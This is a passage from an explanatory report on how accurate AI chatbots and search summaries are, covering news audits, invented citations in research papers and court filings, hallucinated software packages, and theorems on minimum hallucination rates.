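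Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported what the Overviews said. GPT-5 graded the answers, while a detector built by Oumi compared every claim with the passages cited for it (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi had usable results from both rounds for 158 questions.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
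| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The newer Overviews were right more often but harder to verify. The share of fully supported answers fell by 14 points, more than the margin of error of about 11 points. The last row gives shares of all answers, although The Decoder describes them as shares of correct answers. The shares of correct answers would be 42% and 60%. In a larger set of 1,609 questions with Gemini 3, 39% of Overviews were correct and fully supported, and about a third of all claims lacked support.

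Google says the study has "serious holes". It is right that SimpleQA contains mistakes, but they affect only about 3% of the questions. Google also says that the questions are unlike ordinary searches, so the 9% error rate may overstate how often errors occur in everyday use. The results on support are weaker for a different reason: Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that the Overview linked to, and Gemini may have used other text. If Gemini 3 draws on such text more than Gemini 2 did, some of the apparent decline in support comes from the method. Even so, readers who follow the links won't find the evidence for those claims.

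Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found a much lower rate, about one unsupported claim in nine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of those claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. The two studies used different questions and checking methods, so comparing them can't show whether Overviews got better or worse.

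### Why the audits differ from laboratory tests

Some of the disagreement between OpenAI and the broadcasters disappears when both count only serious inaccuracies. OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses to prompts from ChatGPT users when browsing was on. In the second BBC round, the broadcasters found significant inaccuracies in about a fifth of the answers from the free ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. The match is partly luck, since the questions were different, but it suggests that the broadcasters' headline figure is so high mainly because they also graded sourcing and context.

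Another part of the gap arises because laboratory trends usually follow a company's best model, while a free product may run an older or cheaper one. OpenAI had released o3 before the broadcasters began their second round, but free users got GPT-4o by default, and Gemini's free version ran the lightweight 2.5 Flash. A new flagship model can therefore improve the laboratory trend for months before most users notice a difference.

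Fresh news is also harder for AI models than settled facts. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, so progress on it is weak evidence of accuracy on today's news. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

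NewsGuard's claims are also difficult because false reports about them may outnumber accurate ones. When they do, even a model that searches well will find plenty of false support. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones are common. More knowledge from training doesn't help much with very recent rumours.

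Finally, auditors and laboratories differ in how they treat a model that declines to answer. On Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test, a wrong answer lowers a model's net score, but declining does not. A companion guide from the EBU lists refusing to answer a legitimate news question as a fault, and NewsGuard counts refusals in its fail rate. A company that made its chatbot more cautious could therefore improve its laboratory results while doing worse in these audits.

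### Are the audits too harsh?

Companies complain that auditors ask unusual questions. NewsGuard does, since two of its three prompts assume the false claim or try to spread it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds that real users do both. This justifies including such prompts, but it doesn't make 35% an estimate of how often ordinary news answers are false. The objection is weaker against the broadcasters, who chose common searches without considering their difficulty. They also lifted the blocks that keep AI tools off many of their websites, so the assistants had better access to sources than usual.

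The complaint that these checks test old models is stronger. By the time the broadcasters published their results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2 among the tools tested in May 2026, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April.

Most audits also lack a comparison with what people would otherwise use. The broadcasters' study did not include blind-graded answers from journalists to the same questions, so it can't show how much worse the assistants were than a person. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers. Hiding the product names stops graders from favouring one assistant, but not from being strict with all of them.

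In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary web search. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared how often chatbots and search results failed completely. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Although this rule favors search engines, the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. For staff who would otherwise do a quick web search, a chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time on questions like these may still be an improvement.

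### Using an audit to judge a product

An audit is good evidence that a product makes a certain kind of mistake. A UK benefits adviser who reads Full Fact's results should expect outdated figures and rules from the wrong nation, and can check for both. The audit is much weaker evidence of how often the adviser's own questions will get a wrong answer, because the questions, subscription and settings will all differ from those tested. An audit of free ChatGPT is even weaker evidence about a paid version that answers from an organisation's own documents.

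The product may also have changed since the audit, sometimes because of it. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries that Bing had summarized incorrectly, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said that some of its answers had already been updated. Someone who repeats an auditor's published questions may therefore get a perfect score from a product that has improved very little. The name of the model can also mislead. A New York Times passage in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* says that Gemini 2 answered "the most complex questions" in October, which implies that another model handled the rest.

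An institution can watch for unannounced changes to a product by regularly running a private set of questions from its own work and recording the date, subscription, language and location each time. It should run the set several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. With 200 questions and an error rate of 5%, chance alone would usually produce between 4 and 16 wrong answers in a run. The real range will often be narrower, because some questions always get the same answer. If a later run has 20 wrong answers, the product, its sources or the facts have probably changed, and the institution should find out which before it relies on the earlier rate again.

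## Invented and unsupported citations

For a citation to be sound, the source must exist, its details (author, title, date and any quoted words) must be right, and it must support the claim. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case that became notorious in 2023, used ChatGPT for research and made all three kinds of error. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in their filings, one case with false quotations and seven misrepresented cases.

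Improvement on the first test, whether a reference exists, can hide failures on the third, whether it supports the claim. Suppose a model invents 30 of its 100 references, and its developer adds a tool that replaces each invented one with a real paper on the same subject. A check for invented references will now find none, but if half of the replacements don't support the claims they're cited for, 15 bad citations remain. Anyone who looks them up will find a real paper with a plausible title. GPT-5.2's results on HalluHard followed this pattern once the model could search.

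People can make the same mistake when they correct a model's work. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The other side's lawyers admitted using AI and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### References that models invent

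In early studies, researchers asked chatbots for references and looked up each one. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references in 84 short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2024 Mikaël Chelli and colleagues asked the same two models and Google's Bard to find studies for 11 published medical reviews. In 2025 Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental health.

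| Study | Model | References | Invented | Wrong details, among real references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 636 for both models | 55% | 43% |
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-4 | 636 for both models | 18% | 24% |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 139 | 40% | – |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 119 | 29% | – |
| Chelli and colleagues, 2024 | Bard | 104 | 91% | – |
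| Linardon and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 176 | 20% | 45% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both studies that tested the two, but the table shows no clear progress after that. The 9-point gap between GPT-4 (29%) and GPT-4o (20%) is within the margin of error of about 10 points. The studies also differ in what they count. Chelli and colleagues treated a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so some of their "invented" references may be real papers cited with the wrong details.

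How often a model invents references depends as much on the topic as on the model. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but nearly 30% on two less studied disorders. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments of this kind between 2023 and 2025. Newer models still get references wrong when they work without search, as GPT-5.2 did on HalluHard.

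A recent date on a reference is a warning sign. In tests of several models, *GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A model without search knows little about papers published near or after the end of its training, but it can still produce plausible titles. Repeating a request also helps, because real references were more likely than invented ones to reappear. However, the references that reappeared most often were famous papers, so this check is least useful for obscure papers, which need it most.

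It is hard to predict how often a new model will invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models in four academic fields, reports that there was no reliable basis for predicting which models, fields or prompt styles would produce more of them. An institution therefore needs to measure the rate in its own subject, using its own style of prompt.

### Invented references in published papers

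Published papers contain far fewer invented references than these experiments suggest, because authors find most of their references elsewhere and check some of those a model gives them. But the share of invented references is rising. Zhao, Wang and their co-authors examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They looked up every title in two large indexes, removed sources that weren't academic, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest. The share of references that still had no match had been stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as normal cataloguing errors and counted only the increase since then as invented.

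By August 2025, the share of references that were invented had reached 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law), 0.39% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four archives took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

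Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. The problem is therefore hard to catch by screening out obviously bad papers. The researchers estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

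The trend continued into 2026 in a smaller study, *Testing Our Foundations*. Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026) confirmed that 3 references were invented in a computing education conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers, affecting 2.3% of the 2026 papers. If the true rate had stayed the same and the inventions were independent, a split as uneven as 17 to 3 would happen about 0.3% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if several inventions came from the same paper, but the rise is probably real.

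Reviewers miss invented citations even at the leading AI conferences, including ICLR and NeurIPS. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found 50 ICLR submissions with at least one invented citation that reviewers had not flagged. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises an analysis of 100 invented citations in NeurIPS papers. Two thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong details. Searching for the title would have raised doubts about most of them.

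The share of invented references in published papers depends on how many references come from a model, how many of those it invents and how many inventions the authors miss, so a rising share doesn't mean that models are getting worse. If 10% of references come from a model that invents 20% of them, and authors miss a fifth of the inventions, then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.4%, of published references will be invented. This is close to the arXiv figure. If the proportion of references that come from models then doubles and the rate at which models invent them halves, the published share stays at 0.4% even though the models have improved.

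### Legal research tools and court filings

Legal research tools connect a model to a database of real cases, which should help keep it from inventing cases. In the best-known study of these tools, Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so a tool could score badly without inventing any cases. They ran their tests in 2024, and the products have changed since.

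More recent tests suggest that the remaining errors are harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on AI-written briefs. The strongest models cited real cases, but even they sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

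Charlotin's database is the main record of invented and unsupported citations that reach the courts. The table combines two copies of it with figures from five other sources: The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* for May 2025; Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* for December 2025; AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) for June 2026; the legal data company Vaquill for October; and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) for November.

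| Date | Cases worldwide | US cases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | – |
| December 2025 | 712 | – |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | – |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | – |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | – |

A news report put the number of US cases at 1,598 by June 2026, but that is almost certainly the worldwide total.

The database doesn't cover every fake citation, because it normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin does include some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning, not a sanction.

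The entries also mostly involve failures of the first test. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the January copy of Charlotin's database, 47 involved fabricated material, and the other three involved only false quotations or misrepresentation. Misrepresentation appeared in 17 of the 50. On HalluHard, by contrast, unsupported claims are far more common than missing sources. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge can show in minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer has misused it.

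The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. The latest figure is certainly too low, because the quarter isn't over and decisions take time to reach the database. This delay affects older figures too. Robert's figures imply 944 decisions from before 2026, but the January copy contained at most 862 of these, so Charlotin has added at least 82 since, an increase of nearly 10%. If the third-quarter figure grows by as much, it will reach about 410, still below the first quarter's 462, so the fall between those two quarters is probably real.

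### Why a count of incidents is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain an invented citation, and how often a court notices and says so:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share that courts record

The next table shows how the count can rise steeply while the tools improve.

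| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that courts record | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 400 |

AFP reported in June 2026 that hallucinations in court filings had increased eightfold in a year. Such an increase can happen even if the error rate of AI models is falling. For example, if AI use rises tenfold and the error rate halves, the number of bad filings rises fivefold. If judges also become more alert and catch twice the share of bad filings, recorded cases rise tenfold.

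Nobody knows the first number in the formula precisely. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to measure it from the style of the documents. In Santa Clara, California, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But the researchers also found that a detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

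Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the documented US incidents by the roughly 40 million cases filed since 2023 and gets about one incident per 41,000 cases. Most of those cases probably involved no AI, at least in the early years, and Clio acknowledges that some bad citations go unnoticed. The result shows how rarely courts report the problem, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether to trust a draft.

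AI use has probably kept growing, so the recent fall in cases is better evidence that the error rate fell than the earlier rise was that it increased. If use grew by 20% between the first and third quarters, and courts recorded the same share of bad filings, the 19% fall in cases would mean that the error rate fell by about a third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But lawyers may also be checking more citations before they file, and errors may be shifting to kinds that courts are less likely to notice. A US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

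The same caution applies to comparisons within the database. In October, Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, but these counts don't show which group makes more errors per filing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts 64% of the British entries in the self-represented category and gives the same warning. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it is also very widely used, and four fifths of the US entries involving lawyers don't identify a tool. These counts cannot establish AFP's suggestion that specialised legal tools are more reliable, though it may well be true.

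### Invented software packages

A model can invent a software package just as it can invent a paper. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. In 2024 Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

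*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, had a rate of 4.8%, similar to the commercial models.

The apparent improvement, modest for commercial models and huge for open ones, needs adjusting because the two studies counted errors differently. The 2024 study checked package names against a fixed list, while the 2026 study checked the live registries and stopped counting certain correct lines of code in which a real package goes by a slightly different name. These corrections cut every model's rate by about a fifth, lowering the average for the five models from 5.6%, slightly above the 2024 commercial average, to 4.5%. Since the 2024 figures probably include some of the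 same false alarms, there is little sign that commercial models improved. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, almost the same as the best of 2026.

The 2026 study tested only one open model, a leading one, while the 2024 average covered many. Smaller open models may still do much worse. The 2026 study's prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the results look too good. One of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini, ran at minimal reasoning effort, which may have made its result worse.

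Invented package names carry a risk that invented papers don't, because an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could catch users of several companies' products. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered only 25 within about six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware. Once someone registers an invented name, simply checking whether the package exists will no longer catch the error.

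### What software can check

Software can easily check whether a cited item exists. It extracts a title, case number or package name and searches a database for a match. Hicks describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Software can check authors, dates and quoted words in much the same way if it has the correct record or the full text.

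A failed search doesn't prove a source is invented. In the study of 111 million references, the first search left 4.9% unmatched, more than ten times the share of arXiv references that turned out to be invented. Most of the unmatched references were real but had badly extracted titles or weren't academic works. A person should therefore check each flagged reference before accusing anyone of making it up.

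Support is harder to check because the program has to interpret both the claim and the source. It must obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and determine whether that passage fully supports the claim. A finding in mice does not support a claim about people. A judge's summary of the losing side's argument appears in the decision but is not the law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong point will also pass a citator, the standard service for checking whether a case is still good law.

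Catching some support failures takes little understanding. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports a check of 1,826 citations for facts about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited to it. The exact rate calls for some caution because it combines failures of the first and third tests and comes from a site devoted to AI's faults. Searching for a figure can also mislead, since a page might give "a third" where the answer gives 33%, or contain the right number about the wrong company.

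People usually check for subtler errors with another language model. HalluHard's grader, for example, agreed with human reviewers on about 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other, so even a perfect checker could not score much higher. Charlotin has built a checker for legal documents, and in one Kansas case it found at least two invented citations and several misrepresentations in a filing that the court had not fully examined. He told AFP that he can't guarantee the checker won't make mistakes.

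A checker this accurate can still save a lot of reading. Suppose a document has 200 citations, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker correctly judges 88% of both the sound and the unsupported ones. It flags about 18 unsupported citations and wrongly flags about 22 sound ones. A person then reads about 40 sources instead of 200, and the checker misses two or three unsupported citations. That may be acceptable in a background memo, but someone still has to read all 200 sources for a court filing, where a single misused case can bring a sanction.

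## What the theorems say about the lowest possible error rate

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proved lower limits on how often language models make errors. Their theorems limit how much a model can answer, or how varied its output can be, without errors. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, so the error rate can have a floor above zero only if the model has to answer. Some commentators have concluded that nobody will ever stop hallucinations, which is more than the theorems prove. Most of the theorems also rest on assumptions that fail for the products people use.

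### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and behaves as a product should.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on the error rate of base models for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday the way they can work out an unfamiliar sum from the rules of arithmetic. To make the task as easy as possible for the model, they assume that the training data contain no falsehoods and that each of the n documents states at most one fact. The documents are an independent random sample of the text the model learns to imitate. The model writes statements without a prompt,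 and its error rate is the share that are false.

The limit depends on how many facts the training data missed. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they would come up in new text, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate:

singleton rate = number of facts that appear exactly once / n

We can see why this works by hiding one document at random and looking for its fact in the others. The search fails only if the fact appeared once, so the chance that the hidden document contains something new is the singleton rate. A fresh document has almost the same chance of containing something new.

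Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements. Of these, 20 million are about people who appear only once, and the other 80 million are about 4 million better-known people. Although 83% of the people appear only once, the singleton rate is 20% because the formula divides by the number of statements, not people. About 20% of new birthday statements would therefore be about someone whose birthday is not in the training data.

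The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. This differs from the usual sense, in which stated confidence matches accuracy. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies in the text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must then be about birthdays that were not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

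The exact bound has three corrections. With probability at least 1 − α,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − M − 3R/α − √(6 ln(6/α) / n)

M is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1, and R is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For birthdays, R is 1/364. At 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the third term alone is 82%, so the bound is useless. At 80% confidence it is about 4%, which leaves a floor of at most 16% on a calibrated model's error rate. This term is much smaller for facts with millions of plausible false versions.

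OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala co-wrote, gives a tighter bound for this kind of fact. It also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. With N training examples and at least m wrong answers available for each question, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ is another measure of miscalibration. With a 20% singleton rate, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the floor is 18.0% minus δ. OpenAI also proves that some perfectly calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time in this case, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is close to the singleton rate. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, though, the corrections exceed 20% and the bound no longer gives a floor above zero.

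The minimum error rate still applies to a model that can output "I don't know", because a calibrated model does so only about as often as such statements appear in its training text, and people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. They find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times, on facts that follow rules, or on claims that a program could check against a supplied document. Papers and books usually appear on many web pages, so the singleton rate for references should be low. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent so many references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

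The singleton rate for a fixed set of facts also tends to zero as the training data grow. It may fall slowly if many of the facts are rare, but the theorem does not set a permanent lower bound on the error rate.

### From recognising errors to making them

OpenAI's paper derives its bound from a more general link between producing errors and failing to recognise them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. Let p(x) be the frequency of statement x in the training text, and p̂(x) the probability that the model produces x. The training text contains no errors.

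Now mix a pile of statements, half from the training distribution and half picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities can sort the pile: accept a statement as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Call the set of accepted statements A, and let e be the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly. Then

error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

The last term compares how often the model produces statements in A with how often they occur in the training text.

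The proof is short. Because each half of the pile counts equally, 2e is the share of errors that the rule accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. The two parts limit the error rate separately:

1. The model produces each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. If the rule accepts 5% of all the errors in E, those errors make up at least 5% of the model's output.
2. The rejected share of valid text is 1 − p(A). The model produces rejected statements almost as often as this, falling short by at most δ. Some of them are valid, but there are at most |V| of those, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest are errors.

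Adding the two parts gives the bound. In the version with prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

In the birthday example, true statements about unseen people make up 20% of valid text, and so 10% of the pile. The rule can't separate them from false ones. If it rejects every statement about unseen people, it misclassifies 10% of the pile, and doubling that gives the singleton rate of 20%.

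The correction δ should be small for a base model. If the model produced the statements in A too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining tends to remove the difference.

The link also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts from the same two words, "out of", in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence don't have this error floor. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out, counts letters reliably. Because this kind of floor depends on the model's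 design, the next release may not have it.

### Questions that defeat any program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much broader conclusion with an argument called diagonalisation. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and count any other answer as an error. They put the models in one numbered list and the questions in another, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

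The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model with the same or a lower number. Model 10 is then wrong on question 10 and every question after it. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so further training doesn't help. The argument works for any list that a program could produce, and for any single model that a computer can run.

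The proof's weakness is that Xu and colleagues construct the set of correct answers so that each model gets some wrong. They give no reason to think that the facts of medicine or case law form such a set. They do give some concrete examples of tasks that models must fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion strings, so a model could not finish in a reasonable time. It could still decline the task, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a system that gets information from outside its training examples.

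Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite number of errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

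One theorem states that, with enough correct training data, a model can have an error probability below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so the training data eventually covers nearly everything that users will ask.

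This would take too much data to be useful as a plan. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible strings of just 10 characters, and the number grows exponentially with length. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not propose the program for practical use. The proof assumes nothing about how language works, so it doesn't account for the patterns that let a real model learn from far fewer examples. It also requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the training questions. The proof does establish that diagonalisation cannot explain the error rates people see today. This agrees with the result on singletons, since in both cases errors become rarer as fewer questions fall outside the training data.

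Neither argument shows how much a model could answer if it abstained whenever necessary. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves that for some families of yes-or-no questions, a program that makes no errors must abstain on some questions that have answers.

In a standard example, a system is asked whether a computer program prints 0 after reading its own code. Suppose the system must never give a wrong answer and must answer whenever the program prints 0 or 1, but may abstain otherwise. Someone could then write a program, D, that queries the system about whatever code it reads, prints 1 if the system says "yes", and prints 0 otherwise. When D reads its own code, it prints 0 or 1, so the system has to answer correctly. But if the system says "yes", D prints 1 and the answer is wrong. If the system says "no" or abstains, D prints 0 and the answer should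 have been "yes". Therefore, no system can meet these requirements.

The same limit applies to deciding which statements a sufficiently rich mathematical theory proves or refutes. It doesn't apply to every formal subject. For example, a program can in principle settle every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Imamura notes that the result is not an estimate of how often real models make errors.

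### Producing new text without errors

Another group of theorems concerns whether a program can learn from examples alone to produce text that is new and correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat the problem as a game. A "language" is an infinite set of strings that represents everything valid. An opponent secretly picks a language, K, from a list available to the program and reveals K's strings one by one. After each, the program must produce a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The program wins if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to K.

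They prove that a program can win for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that, for most such lists, no program can work out which language the opponent chose.

The program can win without knowing K because one answer can be correct for several possible Ks. Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some number, and the opponent has revealed 12 and 24. K could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Since 36 belongs to all six languages, it is correct whichever one is K. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general method. The program builds a chain of languages that fit the examples, each a subset of the one before, and picks a string from a language far down the chain. Eventually the chain includes K, and every language after K is a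 subset of it, so the chosen string belongs to K. If the list of languages is finite, the number of examples needed depends only on the list, according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

Playing safe has a cost. If K is really the multiples of 4, a program that sticks to multiples of 12 is always right but never produces 4, 8 or 16. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that programs usually can't avoid this cost. They ask for two things as the number of training examples grows:

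- Consistency: the chance that the model is able to produce anything outside K, or anything it saw in training, falls to zero.
- Breadth: the chance that the model is able to produce every unseen string in K rises to one.

For most lists, no model in a large class, which includes those that write one word at a time, can have both properties. A model that had both would be able to produce exactly the strings in K, which would reveal which language the opponent chose, and Gold and Angluin had shown that this is impossible. But if the training data also include strings marked as wrong, a model can have both properties for any countable list, so Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that corrections in post-training may be crucial.

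These definitions are much stricter than any user needs. A model fails on consistency if it could ever produce a false sentence, even once in a trillion outputs, and on breadth if it leaves out even one true sentence. The theorem therefore shows that no model can meet both definitions, but it doesn't give an error rate for a model that covers most of a subject.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, change the game to let a program make errors forever, as long as the share of steps so far with an error is at most a limit β plus an amount that shrinks to zero. A program that errs only on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets a limit of zero, because its error rate keeps falling toward zero. It makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1%).

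They prove that for every β above zero, there is a collection of languages for which the lowest error rate a program can achieve is β. Such collections must be uncountable, meaning they contain too many languages to number. Any language that can be defined with a finite set of rules belongs to a countable collection, where Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program eventually stops making errors.

Panigrahi and colleagues show that, for some collections, a program can't cover more than a certain share of the language however many errors it is allowed, and covering less doesn't lower its error rate.

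They also separate the share of outputs that are wrong from the share of distinct statements that are wrong. Suppose a model produces 1,000 statements, of which 980 repeat the same 20 truths and 20 are different falsehoods. Its error rate is 2%, but half of its distinct statements are false. An institution that stores a model's answers in a database could therefore raise the database's error rate by removing duplicates.

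### How abstention, search and post-training change the limits

For patternless facts, the link between errors and coverage is simple. If a model attempts more questions than it knows the answers to, the rest are guesses, so on average

wrong-answer share ≥ (share attempted − share known) × (1 − chance of a lucky guess)

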